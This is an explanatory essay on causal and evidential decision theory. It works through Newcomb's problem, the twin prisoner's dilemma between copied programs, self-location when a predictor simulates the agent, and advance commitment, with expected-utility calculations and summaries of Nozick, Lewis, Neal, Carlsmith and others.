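# Causal decision theory and control through correlation: self-location and logical causation

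## How causal and evidential decision theory evaluate a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent lists the possible outcomes, gives each a number for how much she wants it (its utility), multiplies that number by the probability of the outcome if she takes the option, and adds up the results. She then takes the option with the highest total. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) agree on this procedure but disagree about what "the probability of the outcome if she takes the option" means. EDT reads it as the probability of the outcome given the news that she took the option. CDT reads it as the probability of the outcome if her act changed, along with whatever the act causes, and everything else stayed as it was.

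The two readings usually agree. Studying for an exam causes a student to do better, and learning that he studied is also evidence that he will do well. The readings disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If one toss lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next, though the first toss does not affect the second. An agent's choice can likewise be evidence about the behavior of a twin who reasons as she does, a computer that runs the same program, or a forecaster who knows her well. CDT does not count what they do as a result of her choice when it is only correlated with that choice, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether that is a mistake.

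### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and Nozick first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in box B if he expected her to one-box, and otherwise left it empty. She knows all of this except what he predicted. In the version analysed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), 99% of his past predictions were right.

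| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For simplicity, let a dollar be a unit of utility.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) sets three conditions on Newcomb's problem. The predictor must finish his work before the agent starts deliberating, so that her deliberation cannot affect box B. He must be as accurate about one-boxers as about two-boxers. And nothing the agent knows about herself may change how accurate she takes him to be, given either choice. The last condition is easy to break, as in a game-show version Neal discusses, where the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that box B is empty before she chooses, and her choice then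 gives her no new evidence about what the box contains.

### The two formulas

Here *a* stands for an act, *o* for an outcome and u(o) for the utility of that outcome. Σ means the sum over all outcomes.

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

The term P(o | a) is a conditional probability, P(o and a) divided by P(a). The agent considers only the possibilities in which she does *a* and finds the share of them in which *o* occurs. The ratio is undefined if P(a) is zero, so an EDT agent who is certain that she will two-box cannot evaluate one-boxing, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out.

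The term P(o | do(a)) uses the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about interventions. It gives the probability of *o* when something sets the act to *a* from outside and leaves the act's own causes unchanged. In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky contrasts conditioning with intervening, using a well-known pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Someone who learns that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy is conditioning on a fact, and should conclude that somebody else did, because Kennedy was certainly shot. Someone who imagines history running as it did up to the last moment, with Oswald then holding his fire, is imagining an intervention, and should conclude that Kennedy probably survives, provided Oswald acted alone.

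CDT predates this notation. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed that an agent should use the probability of the conditional "if I did *a*, then *o* would happen" to evaluate an act. Lewis later proposed that the agent weigh complete hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend on her acts. In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that box B is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, versions of CDT make the same recommendations when their background assumptions hold, and they all recommend two-boxing here.

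### Conditioning and intervening on the same graph

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws Newcomb's problem this way, adding a variable for the agent's disposition to take one box or two. One arrow runs from her disposition to her act, and another runs from her disposition to the prediction, because the predictor forecasts her choice by finding out what sort of chooser she is. The prediction determines what is in box B, and those contents and her act determine her payoff. No arrow joins the act and the prediction in either direction, because the prediction came earlier and she has not seen it. They are correlated only because they share a cause.

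Now put numbers on the graph. Suppose the agent thinks herself equally likely to have either disposition, that she acts as she is disposed to, and that the predictor reads dispositions correctly 99% of the time. Her beliefs then look like this:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is disposed to one-box, and does | 49.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| She is disposed to two-box, and does | 0.5% | 49.5% | 50% |

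To condition on one-boxing, she strikes out the lower row. Half of the probability remains, and box B is full in 49.5 parts out of those 50, or 99%. To condition on two-boxing, she strikes out the upper row instead, and the probability that box B is full falls to 0.5 parts in 50, or 1%. Her act is evidence about her disposition, which is evidence about the prediction. The inference runs backwards along the arrow from disposition to act, then forwards along the arrow from disposition to prediction. Statisticians call this route a backdoor path.

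If the agent already knew her disposition, EDT could not compare the two acts. In the table a disposition settles the act, so she would give the other act probability zero. If a disposition only made the matching act likely, both acts would stay possible. Knowing her disposition, she would then give box B the same probability of being full whichever act she conditioned on, and even EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Ellery Eells built a defence of EDT on this point, called the "tickle defence" because the agent notices the inner state that drives her choice. Neal's condition about private knowledge excludes such cases from the standard problem.

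Intervening takes a different route. The graph lets the agent write the probability of each full case as a product:

P(disposition) × P(act | disposition) × P(prediction | disposition)

The operation do(one-box) cuts the arrow that runs into the act. In the product, this means deleting the middle factor and setting the act to one-boxing by hand. The other two factors stay as they were. So

P(full | do(one-box)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

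and the sum for do(two-box) is the same, because the act appears nowhere in it. In terms of the table, she strikes out neither row and reads the total of the "full" column. If she had started with probability *q* of being disposed to one-box, the result would be 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), again for both acts.

Some critics think CDT goes wrong by severing an agent's act from her disposition. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) objects that this treats the act as though nothing had caused it. A causal decision theorist can reply that she doesn't believe the act is uncaused. An engineer who asks what would happen if someone closed a valve doesn't assume that valves close without a cause; she wants to separate the effects of closing the valve from what usually accompanies its closing. The objection is stronger when the act and the prediction come from the same calculation,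 because it is then less clear how one could differ while the other stayed the same.

### What each theory recommends

For EDT the values at 99% accuracy are:

V(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT recommends one-boxing by a margin of $979,000, but it also recommends one-boxing at much lower accuracy. If the predictor's accuracy is *R*, one-boxing has the higher value whenever 1,000,000*R* exceeds 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *R*), which Neal simplifies to *R* > 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 60% accuracy, but EDT still favors one-boxing there, by $600,000 to $401,000.

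For CDT, write *p* for the probability that box B is full. Since intervening on the act leaves *p* alone, the same *p* goes into both lines:

U(one-box) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

U(two-box) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Subtracting one from the other cancels *p*, so two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 whether the agent is nearly sure that box B is full, nearly sure that it is empty, or unsure. The predictor's accuracy can affect only *p*, so it doesn't change this result either.

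This is the dominance argument for two-boxing in numerical form. An option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and in each column of the payoff table the lower entry exceeds the upper by $1,000. Dominance reasoning can fail when the act influences the state. A student might argue that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. But whether he passes depends on whether he studies. A causal decision theorist therefore applies dominance only to states that the act cannot influence, such as the contents of box B. An evidential decision theorist also requires that the act not be evidence about the states, and so does not apply dominance here, because the choice is evidence about what box B contains. Much of the dispute is over which restriction is right.

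Relabelling the states does not change how CDT evaluates the choice. If the states are "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", neither option dominates, because two-boxing pays $1,000 if he was right and $1,001,000 if he was wrong, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if he was right and $0 if he was wrong. But if the agent took both boxes, the predictor would be right only if he had predicted two-boxing, which has probability 1 − p. The CDT value of two-boxing is therefore still $1,000,000p + $1,000.

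Although *p* cancels out of the comparison, it still affects how much a CDT agent expects to receive, and therefore which side bets she accepts. Yudkowsky describes a variant in which she can also pay $900 to exempt her winnings from a 50% tax. Suppose two-thirds of people one-box, and she takes this as her probability that box B is full. She will two-box and pay the fee to protect the million dollars she thinks is probably in box B. But the predictor foresaw that she would two-box and left box B empty, so she ends up with $100 instead of the $500 she would have kept without paying the fee. The obvious fix is to have her revise *p* in light of the choice she is inclined to make, and recalculate until her choice settles. In the original problem, without the tax, this lowers *p* to about 0.01. She then expects $11,000 from two-boxing and thinks that one-boxing would have brought her $10,000.

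An EDT agent almost always gets the million. Critics of CDT taunt its defenders by asking, "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" The defenders usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that the one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer had she taken both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares move the discussion from the act to the kind of agent who performs it. They answer that the predictor pays people for the act he expects of them, whatever reasoning leads to it, so a rational agent need only be someone who predictably takes one box.

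### Assessing an act and assessing a policy

Suppose the agent hears about the boxes a day early, before the predictor has examined her, and can sign a binding contract to one-box. Her decision can now influence the prediction. On the graph, she is setting her disposition, and both arrows that leave it remain in place. CDT's formula now gives $990,000 for a disposition to one-box and $11,000 for a disposition to two-box, so a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for the contract. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, she would pay up to $1,000 to get out of it.

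A day early, she evaluates a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action and is the same wherever she faces the same situation. The ex ante optimal policy has the highest expected utility when she assesses the whole problem in advance and takes into account everything that depends on the policy. In Newcomb's problem with this predictor, that policy is to one-box. When she assesses the act instead, she starts later, with box B already full or empty, and considers only what the act adds.

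*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) shows that one-boxing can be the worse policy even when the predictor has a good record. Sjölander scores a decision theory by the average payoff if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow it. CDT beats EDT when switching people from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. If the predictor detects how people reason with 99% accuracy, the switch raises that chance by 98 percentage points, and EDT wins easily. A predictor who uses only age and sex could also have a good record, if these happen to correlate with one-boxing. But teaching people a new decision theory changes neither their age nor their sex, so the predictions would stay the same and CDT would score $1,000 higher.

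When the policy does influence the prediction, both camps accept the figures but disagree about what follows from them. A causal decision theorist can say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a theory is the correct account of rational choice if, by its own standards, its followers should abandon it before the next such problem. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time as a consequence of judging each act by its effects.

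Two repairs try to keep a causal formula while also counting outcomes that correlate with the agent's choice. The first changes her beliefs about which instance of herself she is, where an instance is any copy, simulation or prediction of her whose output matches her choice. If the predictor works by simulating her, she may be the simulation, in which case her choice causes what goes into box B. Neal argues that CDT then recommends one-boxing. The second repair changes what counts as a cause. In functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure instead of on a single physical act, and a correct prediction changes along with that output. *Operationalizing FDT* describes this as logical causation, in which the fact that her algorithm one-boxes causes the fact that the million is in the box.

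## The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the twin version, the players are two copies of a deterministic computer program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Both copies receive the same inputs, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Each copy's only goal is to maximize its own payoff.

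| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses these payoffs in a story about human twins who rob a bank. Each player's payoff is the sum of 2 if they defect and 3 if their twin cooperates.

Let *q* be the probability that a player gives to its twin's cooperation. The player's act has no effect on the twin, so CDT uses the same *q* for both acts:

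U(cooperate) = 3q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

U(defect) = 5q + 2(1 − q) = 3q + 2

Defecting yields 2 more than cooperating whatever probability the player assigns to its twin cooperating (5 against 3 if the twin cooperates, 2 against 0 if the twin defects), so a CDT player defects. EDT instead conditions on the act, and since the twin is certain to match, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2. Two copies of a program that follows EDT therefore earn 3 each, while two copies of one that follows CDT earn 2 each.

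### Two Newcomb problems side by side

These sums have the same form as the ones for Newcomb's problem, with 2 in place of the visible thousand and 3 in place of the million. Nozick's 1969 paper on the problem included a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem, in which both players' choices are assumed to be predictable instead of just one player's.

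Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version, each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner does not take his own $1,000. The only apparent difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on the other prisoner's choice rather than on a prediction.

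Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction could come during or after the agent's choice, as long as he cannot affect it. No one has to form a belief about him either, because a machine could pay out according to the result of any process that would have supported a prediction. One such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of his predicament and see whether it takes its thousand. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

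EDT and CDT can disagree even if the other prisoner is a poor replica of the agent. Lewis calculated that they disagree once the agent's average confidence in a match exceeds (1 + r)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, this threshold is 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. For prizes of 2 and 3, it rises to five-sixths, which identical programs still exceed because they match every time.

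Lewis would defect no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were of deciding alike. His reason was the dominance argument, with his partner's choice in place of the contents of box B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce one.

### Does an agent control its twin?

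In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls defecting against an exact copy "totally crazy". In his version of the dilemma, the authorities copy an AI system and put the copies in identical simulated rooms. Each copy can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. The copies are so far apart that even a signal travelling at the speed of light would arrive too late to affect the other's choice.

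If one copy wants certain words to appear on the other's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. It couldn't make the whiteboards differ, however inventive it was, even if someone offered it ten million dollars. Flipping a coin inside the simulation wouldn't help, because the other copy's coin would land the same way. Carlsmith concludes that each copy controls, in a sense that matters for choice, what the other writes and which button it presses. This leaves only two of the four cells in the payoff table, so the agent is choosing between payoffs of 3 and 2.

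In reply to the objection that the twin's choice is already fixed, Carlsmith points out that the agent's own choice is fixed too. Suppose the program is copied on Monday and both copies choose on Friday. The program's code, its state on Monday and its later inputs determine what both copies will do. Compatibilists about free will hold that an agent can still choose freely in a deterministic world. If they are right, the agent freely chooses on Friday something that the facts on Monday already determined. The agent does not change those facts in the way someone might change the contents of a fridge from milk to juice, but in a deterministic world nobody changes the future in that way either, because only one future was ever going to happen. Carlsmith thinks that if an agent can nevertheless control its future, it can control its twin's choice in much the same sense.

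Leslie (1991) had argued similarly, using a universe with two matching halves. A person in one half who wants to kill a bird in the other can do so by throwing a stone at the bird in front of him, because his double will throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing". He conceded that it is not true causation but thought it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

Carlsmith also objects to CDT's arithmetic. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its twin will defect. With the payoffs above, CDT values cooperating at 0.03 and defecting at 2.03. But the agent knows that if it cooperates it will receive 3, so 0.03 is the wrong amount to expect. Changing *q* doesn't solve the problem, because the formula uses the same *q* for both acts, whereas the twin is certain to make the same choice as the agent.

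A causal decision theorist can answer that 0.03 is part of a comparison that isolates what the act itself adds, not a forecast of what cooperators earn. In that comparison, defecting adds 2. She can also question why the two mismatched cells should drop out of the table. If the program is going to defect, its code and inputs rule out mutual cooperation as firmly as they rule out a mismatch, so strictly only mutual defection is possible. Mutual cooperation stays in the table only because the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, although it knows that its twin will do the same.

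This reply weakens the claim that logic alone leaves the agent with a choice between 3 and 2. Carlsmith can still make his point about expectations, but it depends on EDT's way of valuing an act, which CDT rejects.

### Richer agents and better opportunities

Cooperators still end up with more, which again raises the objection "why ain'cha rich?" Causalists reply that the agents had different options. An agent whose twin cooperates can get 3 or 5, while one whose twin defects can get 0 or 2. Because identical programs make the same choice, cooperators always have the better options but take the 3 instead of the 5, while defectors have the worse options and take the 2 instead of the 0. On this account, comparing their earnings is like judging two investors by their final wealth when one started with far more money.

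According to a note in Elga's *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, the two sides mean different things by an available outcome. For the causalist, an outcome is available if the agent would get it by acting differently while everything outside its causal influence stayed the same, so 5 is available to every cooperator. An opponent can say that an outcome is available only if an agent in this situation could end up with it. No program has ever earned 5 against an exact copy with the same inputs, and none ever will. By this standard, cooperators and defectors had the same two outcomes to choose from, and the defectors took the worse one. The earnings alone don't show which standard is right.

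The twin case makes it harder to defend CDT by saying that irrational agents sometimes do better. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique by a decision theorist, calls this standard lore and gives blackmail as one example. Defenders of two-boxing say the same about Newcomb's problem. But as Carlsmith notes, the twin dilemma has no predictor who rewards irrationality. The causalist can still say that cooperators are lucky to have cooperative partners. However, the partner is a copy of the agent's own program, so an agent has a cooperative partner exactly when it is itself disposed to cooperate.

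### An agent that does not know whether it is A or B

So far, the agent has known which player it is and treated the twin as somebody else. Now suppose the two instances are A and B, and the agent knows everything about the setup except which one it is. It can't work this out from its inputs, because both instances have the same ones. Let *x* be its credence that it is A. Under CDT, the agent can calculate what cooperating would cause if it is A, do the same for B, and weight the results by *x* and 1 − *x*.

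This makes no difference if the agent wants only its own payoff, meaning A's payoff if it is A and B's if it is B. In either position, cooperating lowers that payoff by 2, whatever the value of *x*. If the agent is B, cooperating also gives A an extra 3, but the agent doesn't care about A's payoff.

Suppose instead that both instances want A's payoff to be as high as possible and are indifferent to B's. Perhaps A's winnings go to a charity that the program supports, while B's winnings go nowhere. Cooperating then has these effects:

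| | Change in A's payoff if the agent cooperates |
|---|---|
| The agent is A | −2 |
| The agent is B | +3 |

As A, the agent gives up the 2 for defecting. As B, it supplies the 3 that A receives when its twin cooperates. Both figures hold whatever the other instance does, so the expected gain from cooperating is

−2x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − 5x

At even credence this comes to 0.5, and CDT recommends cooperating. It would recommend defecting only if the agent's credence in being A rose above 0.6.

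The recommendation to cooperate is also stable. If the agent expects the other instance to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 2.5 (the average of 5 if the agent is A and 0 if it is B). If it expects the other instance to defect, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting is worth 2. So an agent convinced that both instances will cooperate still has a causal reason to cooperate.

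Yet these sums include payoffs of 5 and 0, which identical programs never receive. CDT still varies one instance's act while holding the other's fixed. It recommends cooperating because the agent may be in the position where A benefits from its act. Cooper and colleagues use this to distinguish the approach from logical causation. An agent that might be a simulation influences either its own physical choice or the prediction, but never both, whereas under logical causation it influences both together.

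The calculation works only if the agent is uncertain which instance it is and would have the same goal as either one. If it is certain that it is A, it gives no credence to being B, so B's act is again part of the background and defecting gains 2. If its goal changes with its location, its credence in being B adds only what B's act does for B. CDT therefore takes another instance's act into account only through the agent's credence in being that instance, and this helps only when the goal is fixed. Cooper and colleagues build the fixed goal into their definition of a decision problem, which has one utility function over final outcomes, whichever position the agent occupies.

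An agent that wanted the highest total payoff for A and B would cooperate without any of this reasoning. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, so it raises the total by 1 even if the agent knows that it is A and that the other player is a stranger.

Decision theory normally takes an agent's goals as given, so a defender of CDT cannot easily insist that a selfish program ought to care about its copy. Carlsmith rejects uncertainty about identity as a general defence of CDT partly for this reason. The defender might say instead that there is no fact about which instance the agent is, since the two are alike in every way that matters to the choice. But if "I" refers to both programs, then "my" act includes what both of them do. This view, like functional decision theory, no longer treats a choice as an intervention on a single physical act.

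### Committing in advance

Another possible way out for a selfish CDT agent is to commit itself before the dilemma begins. Suppose the program can rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy before the authorities copy it. The authorities then copy the rewritten program, both copies cooperate, and each gets 3 instead of 2. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes this better outcome, and the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff to make it.

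Now suppose the chance to rewrite comes an hour after the copying. The rewrite would affect only one of the programs and lower its payoff by 2, so CDT recommends against it. The payoffs are the same as before, and without the rewrite the twins would still match. Carlsmith's own argument for cooperating works equally well before and after the copying, which he regards as a strength.

*Operationalizing FDT* calls the kind of commitment that a CDT agent would make "son-of-CDT". It covers only correlations that the commitment itself causes, so a twin isn't covered just because it acts later. Suppose the authorities save a copy of the program at seven o'clock, the program can rewrite itself at eight, and the authorities run the saved copy against it at nine. The copy acts after the rewrite but isn't affected by it, so CDT gives the program no reason to bind itself to cooperate with that copy.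 Cooper and colleagues give a similar example in which Newcomb's predictor bases his forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. At any point after her birth, CDT recommends planning to take both boxes.

If the saved copy gets the same chance to rewrite itself, with the same inputs, and makes the same decision, then the decision to commit is another twin dilemma. Binding itself to cooperate lowers the program's payoff by 2 whatever the copy decides, and the program's decision does not cause the copy's. CDT therefore recommends against committing, so neither program commits and both get 2.

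Carlsmith grants the causalist that even when committing early is beneficial, this is weak evidence that cooperating later is rational. If a powerful being gave millions to anyone who believed that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend the commitment and still recommend defecting to an agent that missed its chance to commit. *Operationalizing FDT* rejects that combination, arguing that a past commitment is not the true reason to cooperate with a twin and that it makes no sense to defect because no commitment was made.

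Some agents never have the chance. The same post gives the example of evidential cooperation in large worlds, the proposal that an agent should cooperate with distant agents who reason as she does, because her choice is evidence about theirs. She is "born into" this correlation. No commitment she makes now will affect how those agents reason, so CDT gives her no more reason to commit to cooperating than to cooperate.

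## Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs a simulation

Neal describes how Newcomb's predictor might forecast the agent's choice by making a replica of her and watching what it does. While the agent waits in an examination room, the predictor measures her brain and body in great detail. He then simulates her deliberating in front of the boxes, using a computer fast enough to finish before she reaches them, and fills box B only if the simulated agent one-boxes. Since her surroundings affect her thoughts, he has to simulate the room as well.

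Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether something is a mind depends on how it works, not what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of a conscious person is also conscious. The simulation seems to remember her life, sees two boxes and weighs the same arguments, so an agent who knows how the predictor works can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation.

### What one-boxing causes in each position

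If she is the original, the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, he has not yet decided what to put in box B, and one-boxing causes him to put in the million. Assume for now that in either position she wants the original to end up with as much money as possible. The original's payoffs are then:

| | She is the original; the simulation one-boxed | She is the original; the simulation two-boxed | She is the simulation; the original will one-box | She is the simulation; the original will two-box |
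|---|---|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it does worse in the last two columns. Let *s* be her credence that she is the simulation. Under CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing is

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

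At *s* = 0.5 the gain is $499,500, the figure Cooper and colleagues give. The gain is positive whenever 1,001,000*s* exceeds 1,000, so CDT recommends one-boxing if her credence in being the simulation is above 1/1001 (just under 0.1%).

The gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing doesn't depend on what the agent expects the other instance to do. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* considers an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, and is 99% sure that both instances will one-box. She values one-boxing at $995,005 and two-boxing at $495,505. If she were 99% sure that both would two-box, the values would be $505,495 and $5,995. The difference is $499,500 in both cases, so an agent who expects to two-box has reason to switch, and one who expects to one-box has no reason to change her mind.

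The predictor can also make mistakes. Neal imagines a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after an accurate simulation. If box B matches the simulated choice with probability *R*, then one-boxing in the simulation raises the probability that the box is full by 2*R* − 1, so the first term of the formula is multiplied by that amount. If the agent gives equal credence to being real and being simulated, CDT still recommends one-boxing when *R* is above 0.5005, which is also EDT's threshold in the ordinary problem. Errors in the simulation itself are harder to handle. Neal finds that if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations to improve his forecast, the agent may do best by choosing at random.

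The simulation argument leaves CDT's formula and its view of causation unchanged. The agent influences either the prediction (if she is the simulation) or the original's choice (if she is the original), never both, and her credences weight the two effects. If one choice did influence both, as functional decision theory holds, one-boxing would gain $1,000,000 and lose $1,000, for a net gain of $999,000. If she gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the original, the simulation argument yields an expected net gain of half that, $499,500.

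### Where the argument came from

In 1979, Lewis called simulation the best example of a predictive process. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds it strange that Lewis and others never asked whether the agent might be the one in the simulation. Neal says he wrote a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He credits two bloggers with finding it independently in late 2005: the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and someone who wrote as "Count Iblis".

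In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior. He imagines a chooser whose mind wanders to a summer camp, a counselor and a forbidden candy bar, and who counts 27 letters in their names and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict that choice, the predictor would have to follow the whole train of thought. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", meaning anyone who can do it reliably can predict everything else about you. By his definition, such a predictor is running a copy of you. Aaronson concludes that he can take the million and still believe that the future does not affect the past.

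Neal (2006) reaches the same conclusion by asking how anyone could predict people so well. He also answers Nozick's argument that a friend who could see into both boxes would tell the agent to take both. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, because the predictor may have simulated the agent without him, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will recommend one box. This second claim holds only if the friend is as unsure as the agent about whether he is in the simulation. A friend who knew that he was looking at the real boxes would still tell the agent to take both.

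Several later authors took up the idea, including Taylor (2016), Critch (2017), and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). Cooper and colleagues then asked whether a similar idea could work for Newcomb-like problems in general.

### Could the agent spot the difference?

The argument works only if the agent can't rule out being the simulation. Carlsmith imagines a case where each instance can read on the wall whether it is the simulation or the original. The simulated agent one-boxes, so the predictor fills box B. The original then takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, which makes the prediction wrong. To predict accurately what people who would exploit such a clue will do, the predictor therefore has to hide it from them.

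Even a crude simulation could give the predictor a good record if most people would choose the same way in both rooms, so an accurate predictor doesn't necessarily hide the difference between them. But a clue about which room the agent is in would have to be strong to change CDT's recommendation. If she starts with credence 1/2 that she is the simulation, she would need evidence a thousand times as likely for the original as for the simulation before that credence fell to 1/1001. Pinching herself is no evidence, as Aaronson points out, because the simulated agent does the same and feels the same.

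Opening the box could be a problem for the simulated agent, because the simulation has to run before the predictor knows what the box should contain. A reader of Aaronson's lecture on free will, *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, asked what the simulated agent would find inside. Another reader suggested that the predictor could end the simulation at that point, since he already has his answer.

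Neal also notes that, according to quantum theory, nobody can copy a person's exact physical state without disturbing it, so a perfect simulation of a human being is impossible. A good simulation might still be possible if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody yet knows whether it does. Neal guesses that the simulated person would be very like the original, but that some people's simulations would often choose differently from them. A participant that was a computer program would avoid this difficulty, because the predictor could copy it exactly and run the copy on a faster machine. Neal sets that case aside, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would amount to two conscious beings or one.

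### A simulation that does not care about the money

So far, the agent has wanted the original to get the money even if she is the simulation. Carlsmith also considers an agent who cares only about herself and expects that, if she is the simulation, the predictor will shut her down as soon as she has chosen. Her choice as the simulation doesn't matter to her, so she considers only the possibility that she is the original. If she is 99% sure that both instances will two-box, then as the original she values one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the simulation, these values fall to $5,000 and $5,500. Two-boxing has the higher value as long as her credence in being the original is above zero.

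Neal accepts that CDT recommends two-boxing to such an agent but thinks her indifference would be bizarre, because the simulated agent's thoughts are nearly identical to the original's and she is never sure that she is not the original. Neal also doubts that her selfishness is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute, and someone who cares about "me" but not about people who closely resemble her would have no reason to care about her own future self. An egoist could answer that her future self will continue her life, whereas the original has a separate life that goes on after the simulation ends.

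Carlsmith replies that this kind of selfishness seems consistent, and that objecting to it criticises the agent's goals rather than her choice, as with the selfish twins. Aaronson avoids the dispute by stipulating that the goal is to maximise the real person's earnings. Neal (2006) also avoids it, by supposing that the agent always meant to give the money to charity, so that both instances have the same goal.

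Even a little concern for the original would be enough. Suppose the simulated agent values a dollar for the original at a fraction *c* of what the original values it at. The expected gain from one-boxing is then

s × c × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

At even credence, this is positive whenever *c* is above 0.001, so only an agent who is almost completely indifferent to the original will two-box. But if such an agent is possible, CDT still recommends two-boxing to some agents who know that the predictor uses a simulation.

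### Predictors who use DNA or a survey

Many versions of Newcomb's problem don't mention a simulation. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett quotes one in which a psychologist may have relied on a gene, a study of the agent's childhood or her answers to inkblot tests. He was wrong about only one of a hundred people who one-boxed and one of a hundred who two-boxed. None of these methods involves simulating the agent's deliberation. If she is sure that the psychologist used only these, she is also sure that she is not a simulation, and CDT recommends two-boxing.

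Neal doubts that such methods could achieve near-perfect accuracy. He challenges anyone who takes the paradox seriously to suggest how a predictor could be that accurate without either an accurate simulation or backward causation. In 2026 he added that a choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface, or on whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation, which knowing someone's group would not reveal.

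Neal thinks two-boxing is correct when the predictor is less accurate. In one of his examples, set in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, the predictor is right 80% of the time and may be using church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if the agent knew exactly how her choice was connected with the predictor's evidence, she would see that she should take both boxes. He argues that since this holds for every possible connection, it also holds when she doesn't know which one is real. On his view, CDT is right to recommend one box when the predictor simulates her and two when the predictor sorts people into groups.

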